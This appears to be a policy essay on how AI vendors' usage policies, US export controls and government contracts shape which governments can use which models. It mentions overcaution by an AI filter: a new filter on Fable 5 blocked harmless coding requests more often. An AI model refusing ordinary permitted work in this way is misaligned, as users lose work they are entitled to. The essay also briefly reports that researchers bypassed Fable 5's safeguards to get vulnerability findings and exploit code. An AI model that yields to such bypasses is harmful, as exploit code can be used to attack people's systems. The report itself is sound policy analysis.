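To enforce the ban, Anthropic must identify the owner behind an account. It reportedly checks signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and pursues "transfer stations" that relay requests through Claude accounts abroad. It can close an offending account as soon as it identifies one, which it could not do with Claude Gov. But owners are hard to identify because relays mix many users' requests, and customers subject to the ban have good reason to hide their parent companies.

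Anthropic describes itself as the only leading AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China. Its ban was new because it covered these overseas operations, a point that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) also emphasised. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, which overlooks OpenAI's earlier absence from the Chinese market.

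Chinese public bodies use other models in place of American ones because the American vendors chose not to supply them. RTÉ links the absence of American products to the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. There is no public sign that the Chinese government tried to negotiate. Anthropic objects to the Chinese state's power over companies, which leaves little to negotiate about.

### The rule on remote access to chips

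A Chinese developer does not need to own advanced chips if it can rent them in another country. Until November 2026, US licensing rules concentrated on who received the hardware. A Malaysian company could buy chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

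The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. Officials decide each application individually.

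Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

Suppose a Chinese carmaker owns a software company in Singapore, which wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre. The order comes to 15.8 million units, so it needs a licence. Splitting it between two sites of 500 chips each would not remove that requirement if the sites are networked to work as one, because the rule adds linked data centres together. An order for 100 chips would fall well below the threshold, at least if the operator had no other Chinese customers.

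The duty continues after delivery. If the Malaysian operator bought its chips for local hospitals and later switched them to the carmaker's subsidiary, it would then need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because the bureau considers them less of a security threat.

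Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and many of the comments are likely to be about the threshold.

The law now requires data centres to do part of what Anthropic does by choice. They must check customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, and they will need contract terms that make customers disclose it. Some may go further than the law requires and refuse every Chinese-owned customer, out of caution about penalties and because that is simpler than counting chips and monitoring each change of use.

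The rule also puts pressure on the countries that host the data centres. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents, subject to reporting. A Malaysian ministry may therefore find it easier to get advanced computing from an American cloud company than from a local one, and the American company's usage policy would then apply. The Commerce Department warns that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter licensing. The exclusion does not cover the UAE, which belongs to one of the older country groups for which, as Morrison Foerster explains, the rule restores the previous licence requirements.

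### Llama and the limits of a licence

Export controls and account closures both depend on the supplier still controlling something the customer needs. Meta gave up most of that control when it let people download the weights of its Llama models. Llama's usage policy barred military uses, warfare and espionage, and the licence allowed Meta to end the agreement with anyone who broke the policy. The user then had to delete the model, but Meta had no technical means of enforcing this.

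On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it could not switch the model off or see what the researchers asked it. In theory Meta could sue, but a lawsuit was unlikely to stop them.

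Three days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. It made similar exceptions for the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 extended them to other allies, including France, Germany and Japan. These exceptions mattered most to governments that would otherwise have obeyed the ban. An American defence contractor has lawyers who read licences, and a court can reach its assets, so it needed Meta's permission in a way the Chinese researchers did not.

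Claude Gov presents a milder form of the same problem, because Anthropic knew who its customer was and could refuse to supply the next version. Meta does not know everyone who has a copy of Llama, and although it can withhold later models, that does not affect the copies already in circulation. Export law would not have covered Llama either, since the 2025 control on weights applied only to closed models.

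### The June 2026 order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the ban as the first known American use of export controls on a specific leading model, and notes that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

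Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. If so, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could get much the same capabilities elsewhere.

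The government lifted the controls on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

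A foreign ministry using Fable 5 could have done little about this. Its contract might guarantee notice before a suspension, but legal orders usually override such guarantees, as in the UK's G-Cloud contract. When service resumed, the ministry's written terms permitted the same uses, but the filter blocked more of its programmers' work. Anthropic had designed that filter in close cooperation with the US government, and other governments had no evident part in it.

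Customers could switch to older Claude models, which the order did not cover. A government that had built its systems to switch models quickly would have been inconvenienced, while one that had tied an important service to Fable 5 would have lost that service for 19 days.

### Which foreign governments get the strongest models

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which asks agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licensing system for new models.

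It also does not name any foreign government as eligible or ineligible. In practice, American organisations have come first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some trusted partners, according to a letter described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anthropic says these were US organisations. The company had been planning to expand its cybersecurity programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported, and the foreign ones had to wait. On the same day, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

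A developer might well call this cooperation voluntary and still feel that it had little choice. The June order had shown that the Commerce Department could immediately block foreign users from a model, without the licensing system that the executive order disclaims.

The preference for American users continued in September. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and confined Mythos 5.1, again the same model with different safeguards, to trusted access programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). It initially limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to include foreign partners. tbreak (2026) described access from the UAE as unconfirmed.

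Foreign governments could therefore use the model itself, but only with the stricter filters. An American power company in the programme could ask Mythos 5.1 to test its defences in ways that Fable 5.1 might refuse to do for an Emirati cybersecurity agency. This could happen even if neither had broken a usage policy, because nationality affected which technical limits applied.

Even the British government had to wait for access to new American models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies." The request is known only through the press, although a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The institute's director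 acknowledged that it lacked access to the new Anthropic model.

The UK's non-binding memoranda with the two companies gave it no claim to a particular model. A binding contract might have secured compensation or a more senior hearing, but it would probably not have secured the model if Washington had turned its request into an order.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government favours American AI in its own purchasing and wants foreign governments to buy it too. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to establish the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that offer complete AI packages abroad. A package includes chips and data centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need, such as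 financing.

The order requires each package to comply with US export controls and the government's policies on end users, but does not mention vendors' usage policies. A health ministry that bought a whole package would presumably accept the cloud company's terms, the model developer's usage policy and the export conditions on the chips together. It might bargain over price, training and where the data is stored, and a large customer could seek exceptions to the usage policy, but Washington would still decide the export conditions.

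Buying everything from one group also makes it harder to replace one part later. A ministry that objected to the developer's ban on facial recognition could switch models only if the package allowed it. This restriction would matter less to a government whose main fear is falling behind than to the European officials who want cloud services that can keep running after a foreign cut-off.

The table below compares the restrictions from the point of view of a foreign government.

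| Restriction | Who set it | Who enforces it | Can the foreign government bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 assurance agreement | Microsoft and G42, in consultation with both governments | The two companies; Washington can also withhold chip licences | The UAE could at national level; a single ministry probably cannot |
| Conditions on chip licences | US Commerce Department | The department, and buyers that screen their own customers | Only through diplomacy |
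| Remote-access rule | US Commerce Department, with a text by the Treasury and the National Security Council | The department, and data centres that check ownership | Operators can apply for licences; governments can lobby or comment |
| Ban on Chinese-owned customers | Anthropic | Anthropic, by closing accounts | No known way to do so |
| Llama's military ban | Meta | Meta, by legal action only | US allies received exceptions; others can ignore the ban at little risk |
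| June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Anthropic, by cutting off access | No sign that any did before the order ended |
| Early limits on Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government | Anthropic, by controlling admission | Only if Washington cooperates |
| American AI Exports Program packages | US government for export conditions, vendors for the rest | The Commerce Department and the vendors | Over commercial terms, and perhaps usage policies |

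## Whether vendor policies work as transnational rules

A few American companies sell AI and cloud services to most of the governments described so far. Their usage policies vary little from country to country, but the governments have ended up with very different terms.

| Case | Outcome | What each side could enforce | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Accepted, partly negotiated, then replaced | Anthropic could not monitor or block uses; the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic | The Pentagon wanted every lawful use and had other willing suppliers |
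| Pentagon and OpenAI | Negotiated, with permission for all lawful purposes | OpenAI says it controls the filters | OpenAI accepted limits tied mostly to existing law |
| US agencies buying through the GSA | Overridden, probably only for work the order covers | Agencies can hold the contractor to the clause; the developer controls its filters | Suppliers' objections narrowed the first draft |
| Israel with Google and Amazon | Overridden, according to leaked terms | Israel can reportedly penalise a suspension | Israel set the terms before choosing the winners |
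| Israel and Microsoft | Accepted | Microsoft disabled some services | Ordinary terms, plus press evidence of a breach |
| United Kingdom (G-Cloud 15) | Accepted, with conditions | The supplier can suspend service, usually after notice and five days | The framework lets suppliers use their own terms |
| Australia (contract template) | Accepted only if the buyer lists the policy | Filters work whether or not the policy applies | The template excludes unlisted terms |
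| EU model clauses | Usually accepted by default | The vendor keeps its ordinary remedies | The clauses barely address permitted uses |
| France and Mistral | Domestic supplier chosen; terms unknown | Unknown | A wish for strategic autonomy |
| UAE with Microsoft and G42 | Unknown for usage policies | Washington can withhold chip licences | No contract can waive US export controls |
| Chinese public bodies | Replaced by domestic models | Anthropic can close accounts it identifies | American vendors chose not to sell |

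The British, Australian and EU rows describe published templates, which show only each government's opening position. The Pentagon and Israeli cases became public largely because someone sued or leaked documents, so they probably make conflict look more common than it is.

No government in these cases is publicly known to have dropped an operation because a vendor's policy forbade it. Governments tolerated policies that did not obstruct anything they badly wanted. When a policy got in the way, they tried to change the contract or switch suppliers. The Israeli unit that lost its Microsoft services comes closest to an exception, but it reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

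The governments also acted at different stages. If the leaks are right, Israel removed Google's and Amazon's power to suspend service before either had won the tender. The Pentagon built Claude into its systems under Anthropic's limits, then demanded that Anthropic remove those limits.

### Why the outcomes differ

Buying power explains these cases poorly. The US government is a far larger customer than Israel's, yet Israel reportedly obtained the more sweeping terms. Anthropic was prepared to lose its Pentagon agreement. The GSA buys for the whole US government and still gave up its any-lawful-use licence after suppliers objected.

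Advocacy groups with no buying power also influenced the GSA's clause. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other groups jointly criticised its political-neutrality rules, and the final text dropped most of them. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told Will that the remaining wording left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

Israel's advantage came partly from putting much of the state's cloud business into one tender with non-negotiable terms, so a bidder had to accept all of them or forgo that business. The UK also buys centrally, but its framework allows suppliers' usage policies. Central purchasing makes it easier for a government to override a policy if it wants to.

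The availability of substitutes explains more. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all competed for Nimbus, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes an earlier example from 2018. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to produce targets and other battlefield intelligence, after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract.

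Willing suppliers seem common. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) surveyed commercial AI companies and found that about 65% trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, while fewer than 2% disagreed. The difficulty and cost of government contracts deterred companies more than ethical worries did. But the survey came before the dispute with Anthropic, and the views of AI companies in general are weak evidence about the few that could build a replacement for Claude.

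A willing supplier may also be unable to take over quickly. In October 2026, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was available. A government can therefore reject a usage policy most easily before it has built its systems around one vendor's model.

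A vendor's home jurisdiction explains permitted uses less well than it explains interruptions that contracts cannot prevent, such as the loss of the ICC prosecutor's email account or the 19 days when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Washington could threaten to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Israel has no such power over companies based in the United States, yet Google and Amazon reportedly promised it never to suspend service.

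Secrecy protects contract terms from outside pressure. Google's employees could not read the Nimbus contract, so the company could tell them that its ordinary policy applied. OpenAI published part of its Pentagon agreement and added stronger surveillance terms within days. Tillipman attributes the change to a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, not to formal legal review. But publicity does not always help the vendor. The Pentagon punished Anthropic the day after Amodei publicly refused its demand.

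Secrecy also distorts the comparison, because quiet compromises rarely become public. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on documents that emerged only in September, more than six months after the agreement. The documents show what the Pentagon wanted but do not prove that OpenAI supplied it.

Most of the open conflicts concern armed forces or intelligence agencies, whose work overlaps most with what vendors forbid. Civilian agencies had less reason to break with Anthropic. The GSA was still offering them Claude for $1 per user in September, while the Pentagon continued to exclude the company (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). But a court had blocked the wider federal ban, so the offer doesn't reflect civilian demand alone. And Nimbus reportedly applies the same terms to civilian ministries and the defence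 establishment.

Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that whether vendor policies work as rules depends on the purchasing route and the contract. That is right about any single purchase, but governments usually choose both the route and the contract, and her argument doesn't explain why they choose differently.

The most plausible account is that the outcome depends on the type of use and the availability of substitutes. Conflicts start when a government wants to do something the policy forbids, which happens mostly in military and intelligence work. The government then gets its way if it does not yet depend on the vendor and another capable supplier will accept its terms. This account rests on few cases, and many of the contracts are secret, so one more leak could change it.

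### The theory of transnational private regulation

Legal scholars use the term transnational private regulation for rules that private bodies make and that shape conduct in several countries without a treaty or statute. *New Foundations of Transnational Private Regulation* (Cafaggi, 2010) describes rules, practices and processes created mainly by companies, non-governmental organisations and independent experts, who may act on their own authority or use powers given to them by national or international law. Such arrangements can supplement or replace cooperation between governments, according to *Transnational private regulation* (Cafaggi, Renda and Schmidt, 2013).

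*The Architecture of Transnational Private Regulation* (Cafaggi, 2012) describes three parties to this kind of regulation. The regulator writes the rules, the regulated must follow them, and the beneficiaries gain when the regulated comply and suffer when they do not. Joining is often voluntary, but the rules are legally binding on those who have joined.

Contracts can apply these rules across borders. Cafaggi's *The Regulatory Functions of Transnational Commercial Contracts* gives the example of a farmer who must comply with a code of conduct on pesticides. If the farmer breaks the code, the buyer can claim damages or a lower price. The farmer may also face a warning, a fine or exclusion under the code. The contractual remedies compensate the buyer, while the code's penalties are meant to restore compliance and deter further breaches.

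A usage policy has a similar structure. The vendor is the regulator, the ministry that signs is the regulated party, and the beneficiaries are people whom the ministry might otherwise track, misidentify or attack. A developer can pass its policy through a reseller to an agency, much as a supermarket passes food safety rules down its supply chain. The UK's notice procedure also aims to restore compliance.

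The people a usage policy is meant to protect usually have no part in writing it. Environmental groups and companies share control of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Microsoft gave Palestinians no vote on how to interpret or enforce its ban on mass surveillance. *The Challenge of Transnational Private Regulation* (2011), a collection of legal essays, argues that scholars need to rethink what makes private regimes legitimate, since these regimes lack the hierarchy of a state. Legitimacy is even harder to establish for vendor policies, because a single company writes, interprets and waives the rules.

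Enforcement is also harder when the regulated party is a state. Cafaggi argues that private regulation needs strong public institutions to be effective and credible. A supermarket suing a farmer can normally rely on a court with no stake in the dispute, but a vendor restricting a defence ministry's use of its AI faces a customer that controls access to classified evidence and may have emergency powers over the vendor. Independent courts can still help. Judge Lin protected Anthropic from retaliation, though her ruling did not make the Pentagon follow the company's usage policy.

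### Four premises, tested on the cases

The argument that vendor policies are de facto transnational rules depends on four premises:

1. The same policies apply in many countries.
2. Governments adjust their conduct to them.
3. Breaches have consequences.
4. The policies persist when powerful customers object.

Many standard policies apply across borders. Israel's Ministry of Defense accepted the same Microsoft terms as other customers, and Anthropic's ban on facial recognition would apply equally to a British or an Australian ministry that accepted it. Negotiated limits vary much more. The surveillance limits in the Pentagon dispute protected only Americans, and Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's Pentagon terms prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners.

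How far Anthropic's rules protect a person can depend on which government is using Claude. Suppose the French police and the US military both want to use it to track a woman in Lyon. Anthropic's general policy forbids the French police to do this without her consent, unless the company has granted them an exception. The two limits Anthropic defended in its talks with the Pentagon would not protect her, even if the military were monitoring the whole city.

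Vendors also grant exceptions customer by customer. Meta waived its military ban on Llama for selected allies, and OpenAI reviews each national security use. Some exceptions extend to how a company trains its model. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its public description of the values and behaviour it wants from the model, does not necessarily apply to models for the US military.

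Vendor policies can contain exceptions and still count as rules, since ordinary law also makes exceptions for soldiers and police. But a statute normally states publicly who qualifies. Microsoft's published exemption for public bodies that answer to an independent judiciary resembles a legal exemption, while a confidential amendment for one ministry is closer to a commercial bargain.

The evidence that governments adjust their conduct is mixed. The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, but nobody has shown that it gave up a planned operation because of them. The clearest adjustments were attempts to escape vendors' control, not to comply with their policies. Israel reportedly barred vendors from suspending service, Hegseth required clauses allowing any lawful use, and the European Commission began scoring suppliers' independence.

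Some compliance may be invisible, since an official who reads a list of forbidden uses and decides not to propose a project leaves no record of a dispute. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) suggests that procurement teams may gradually adapt their expectations to a dominant supplier's limits. This is plausible, especially for small agencies that rarely negotiate, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure whether it happens.

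Vendors sometimes withdraw service when customers breach their policies. Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli military unit, and Anthropic closes the accounts of Chinese-owned customers when it identifies them. But Meta could do little about the Chinese military researchers who adapted Llama. In the United States, Tillipman explains, a contractor in a dispute with the government must typically keep working and seek compensation later. The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements do not guarantee even that procedure. Ending the contract would prevent further misuse but would not undo the use that caused the dispute.

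Private rules are also much weaker when a customer that breaks them can switch to a more lenient regulator. A farmer excluded from a certification scheme may lose access to every large supermarket, but the Israeli military had two other cloud suppliers, both of which had reportedly promised never to cut it off.

A vendor's policy can survive government pressure without restraining the government. Anthropic kept its two limits despite the designation, which shows that a company can hold out even when the consequences are serious. But it had already offered to give up all its other restrictions. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, and Anthropic's limits did not restrain the Pentagon's later use of other models.

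The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder for other vendors to resist. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That wording gives weight to the customer's interpretation of a contract. A vendor may now hesitate to train a model to refuse uses the vendor believes the contract forbids.

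Vendor policies work more like defaults than transnational rules. They apply to buyers that do not object or that have no alternative, but a determined government with another supplier can usually avoid them. They can still matter a great deal to small buyers that rarely negotiate.

Governments would find it harder to avoid a common industry standard than a single vendor's policy. Cafaggi finds that private regimes often start out fragmented but tend to consolidate as they mature. If all the leading developers refused to allow mass surveillance of anyone, a government would have far fewer alternatives. So far competition has worked against such a standard, since OpenAI agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes after Anthropic had refused.

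### Who should set the limits

Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping its limits. The first was that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. This warning deserved weight because a developer tests its own models and knows many of their faults, but it would lose force if the models became reliable enough. The second was that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance. This argument becomes stronger as models improve, because better models make it easier to monitor large numbers of people.

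Rosen agrees that the law has serious gaps. Systems that recommend targets but leave the attack to a human may fall outside rules on autonomous weapons, and militaries have already used such systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

But technical knowledge does not qualify a company to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Vendors may not know how a customer uses their products. Anthropic, for example, had no access to deployed versions of Claude Gov. Vendors' expertise is a good reason to require them to disclose faults and to let them refuse unsafe work, but a weaker one for giving them the final say over public policy.

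Toh and Mullins quote the Pentagon's Emil Michael objecting to leaving the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". Abiri agrees that companies should not decide, but for different reasons. Claude operates in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. Abiri thinks legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should determine whether AI may identify bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

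Abiri also uses Anthropic's research to argue that the public could take part. In 2023 the company invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Their principles overlapped by about 50% with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well on language and reasoning tasks as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on nine social measures. The experiment shows that public participation is feasible and can change the result, but it does not show that a group of this size could settle military policy.

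Michael and Abiri would give the decision to different institutions. An any-lawful-use clause leaves it largely to the executive branch, whose lawyers interpret the law when the military acts. Hegseth imposed the clause by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Abiri wants public institutions to set the principles. An appeal to elected government therefore supports the Pentagon's position only where elected representatives have set the limits.

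Foreigners have little say under either arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* acknowledges that lawful use seems a reasonable standard on its face, because governments have legal duties to protect their citizens' rights. Those duties reassure the woman in Lyon much less when the US military is watching her. She can't vote in American elections and has no say in Anthropic's policy, and even Anthropic's experiment in public participation included only Americans. Treaties or French law could represent her better, but only if the US government accepted or respected them.

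Tillipman's objection to setting limits by contract applies no matter who negotiates them. She calls the American system "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. A contract binds only the parties, who can amend it without public debate. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated theirs in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed". Rosen also objects that the two negotiated the safeguards behind closed doors and without congressional oversight.

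Defenders of contractual limits can answer that legislatures have been slow to act and that a weak safeguard is better than none. Tillipman accepts that filters controlled by OpenAI could block a forbidden use in real time, which a later lawsuit could not do. However, Hegseth told the Pentagon in a memorandum to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

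Tillipman is right that contracts are a poor long-term substitute for law, but that does not show that governments would be better restrained if vendors dropped their usage limits now. Abiri worries that people will mistake company rules for the public institutions that are still missing. To reduce that risk, legislators could treat the limits vendors have already negotiated as proposals to debate, amend or reject.

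Another objection is that dependence on vendors weakens the state. Toh and Mullins trace the problem to decades of privatisation in defence. During the Second World War, US planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons. From the late 1970s the government increasingly outsourced development and lost much of its own expertise. Taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, a command platform used for targeting, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

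Vendors can also shape military decisions without giving orders. Wei and Shu describe how a supplier can build in refusals, change a model through an update or threaten to withdraw it. A military may not be able to find out why a model refused a request. They recommend that states run their own software for assigning tasks, applying restrictions, keeping records and approving actions, which would make commercial models replaceable. Toh and Mullins likewise want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data that military AI relies on, while continuing to buy some commercial technology.

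Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, recommends that governments use models whose weights they can hold themselves, so that no vendor can withdraw them. But Grogan's claim that open models have caught up with the best closed ones is out of date. In late 2026 open models were some months behind, and many Western defence ministries would be reluctant to use the strongest ones, which were Chinese.

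These remedies would reduce dependence on vendors but would also remove a check on the state. A ministry that could quickly replace any model would have little reason to accept a vendor's ban on mass surveillance. Toh and Mullins also want human control and accountability over the use of force, which owning the technology does not guarantee. Governments no longer bound by vendors' policies would need enforceable limits of their own.

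### Whether American terms become the world's default

A rival view is that the largest buyer, rather than the vendor, ends up setting the rules for everyone. A company that loosens its terms for the Pentagon might offer the same terms to other governments. Allies might also copy the American clause to make joint operations easier. Elke Schwarz told Ball that the Anthropic dispute had drawn attention to the United States as "the norm setter", and that the country was setting norms at "an extremely low level".

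There is little public evidence of such a spread so far. No allied government is publicly known to have adopted an any-lawful-use clause modelled on the Pentagon's, and the GSA dropped a similar permission from its draft. Israel's Nimbus terms date from 2021, more than four years before Hegseth's memorandum, so governments can arrive at the same idea without copying the United States.

This lack of evidence only weakly supports the opposite conclusion. Allies have had less than a year to respond, and many defence contracts are secret. The UK's G-Cloud 15 still gives vendors' policies a high rank, but officials published its terms in 2025, before the Pentagon made its demand general policy, so later contracts will be a better test.

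| Possible evidence | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| An ally adds the Pentagon's wording to a template that previously lacked it, and officials cite the US clause | Direct copying |
| A joint military programme requires suppliers to accept every lawful use | Spread through shared purchasing |
| A vendor offers allied ministries its Pentagon terms without a request from them | Spread through the vendor |
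| A vendor removes a ban for all customers soon after a Pentagon agreement | Possible spread, if internal documents or statements link the two |
| Allies renew contracts with vendors' limits intact or write stricter limits | Resistance to the US terms |

The Pentagon's terms could also provoke a reaction in Europe, as the exposure of US surveillance did, if governments there conclude that American vendors protect only Americans. Ball recalls that Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures strengthened European demands for data sovereignty and contributed to later EU technology laws. The companies had to comply, and Meta put the work for one of those laws alone at 590,000 engineer hours. Chatham House argued that the treatment of Anthropic had already damaged trust in American AI, just as Washington was promoting it abroad.

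An American decision could affect allies even if none of them copied the clause. Palantir licenses the Maven Smart System to US allies, and NATO has acquired it. Rosen identifies Palantir as the main supplier of Anthropic's models to the UK Ministry of Defence. The Pentagon's designation still lets Palantir use Claude in work for other customers, but maintaining separate American and British versions would cost money. If Palantir removed Claude from both, British users would lose the model and any limits that came with it, without their government changing any contract terms.
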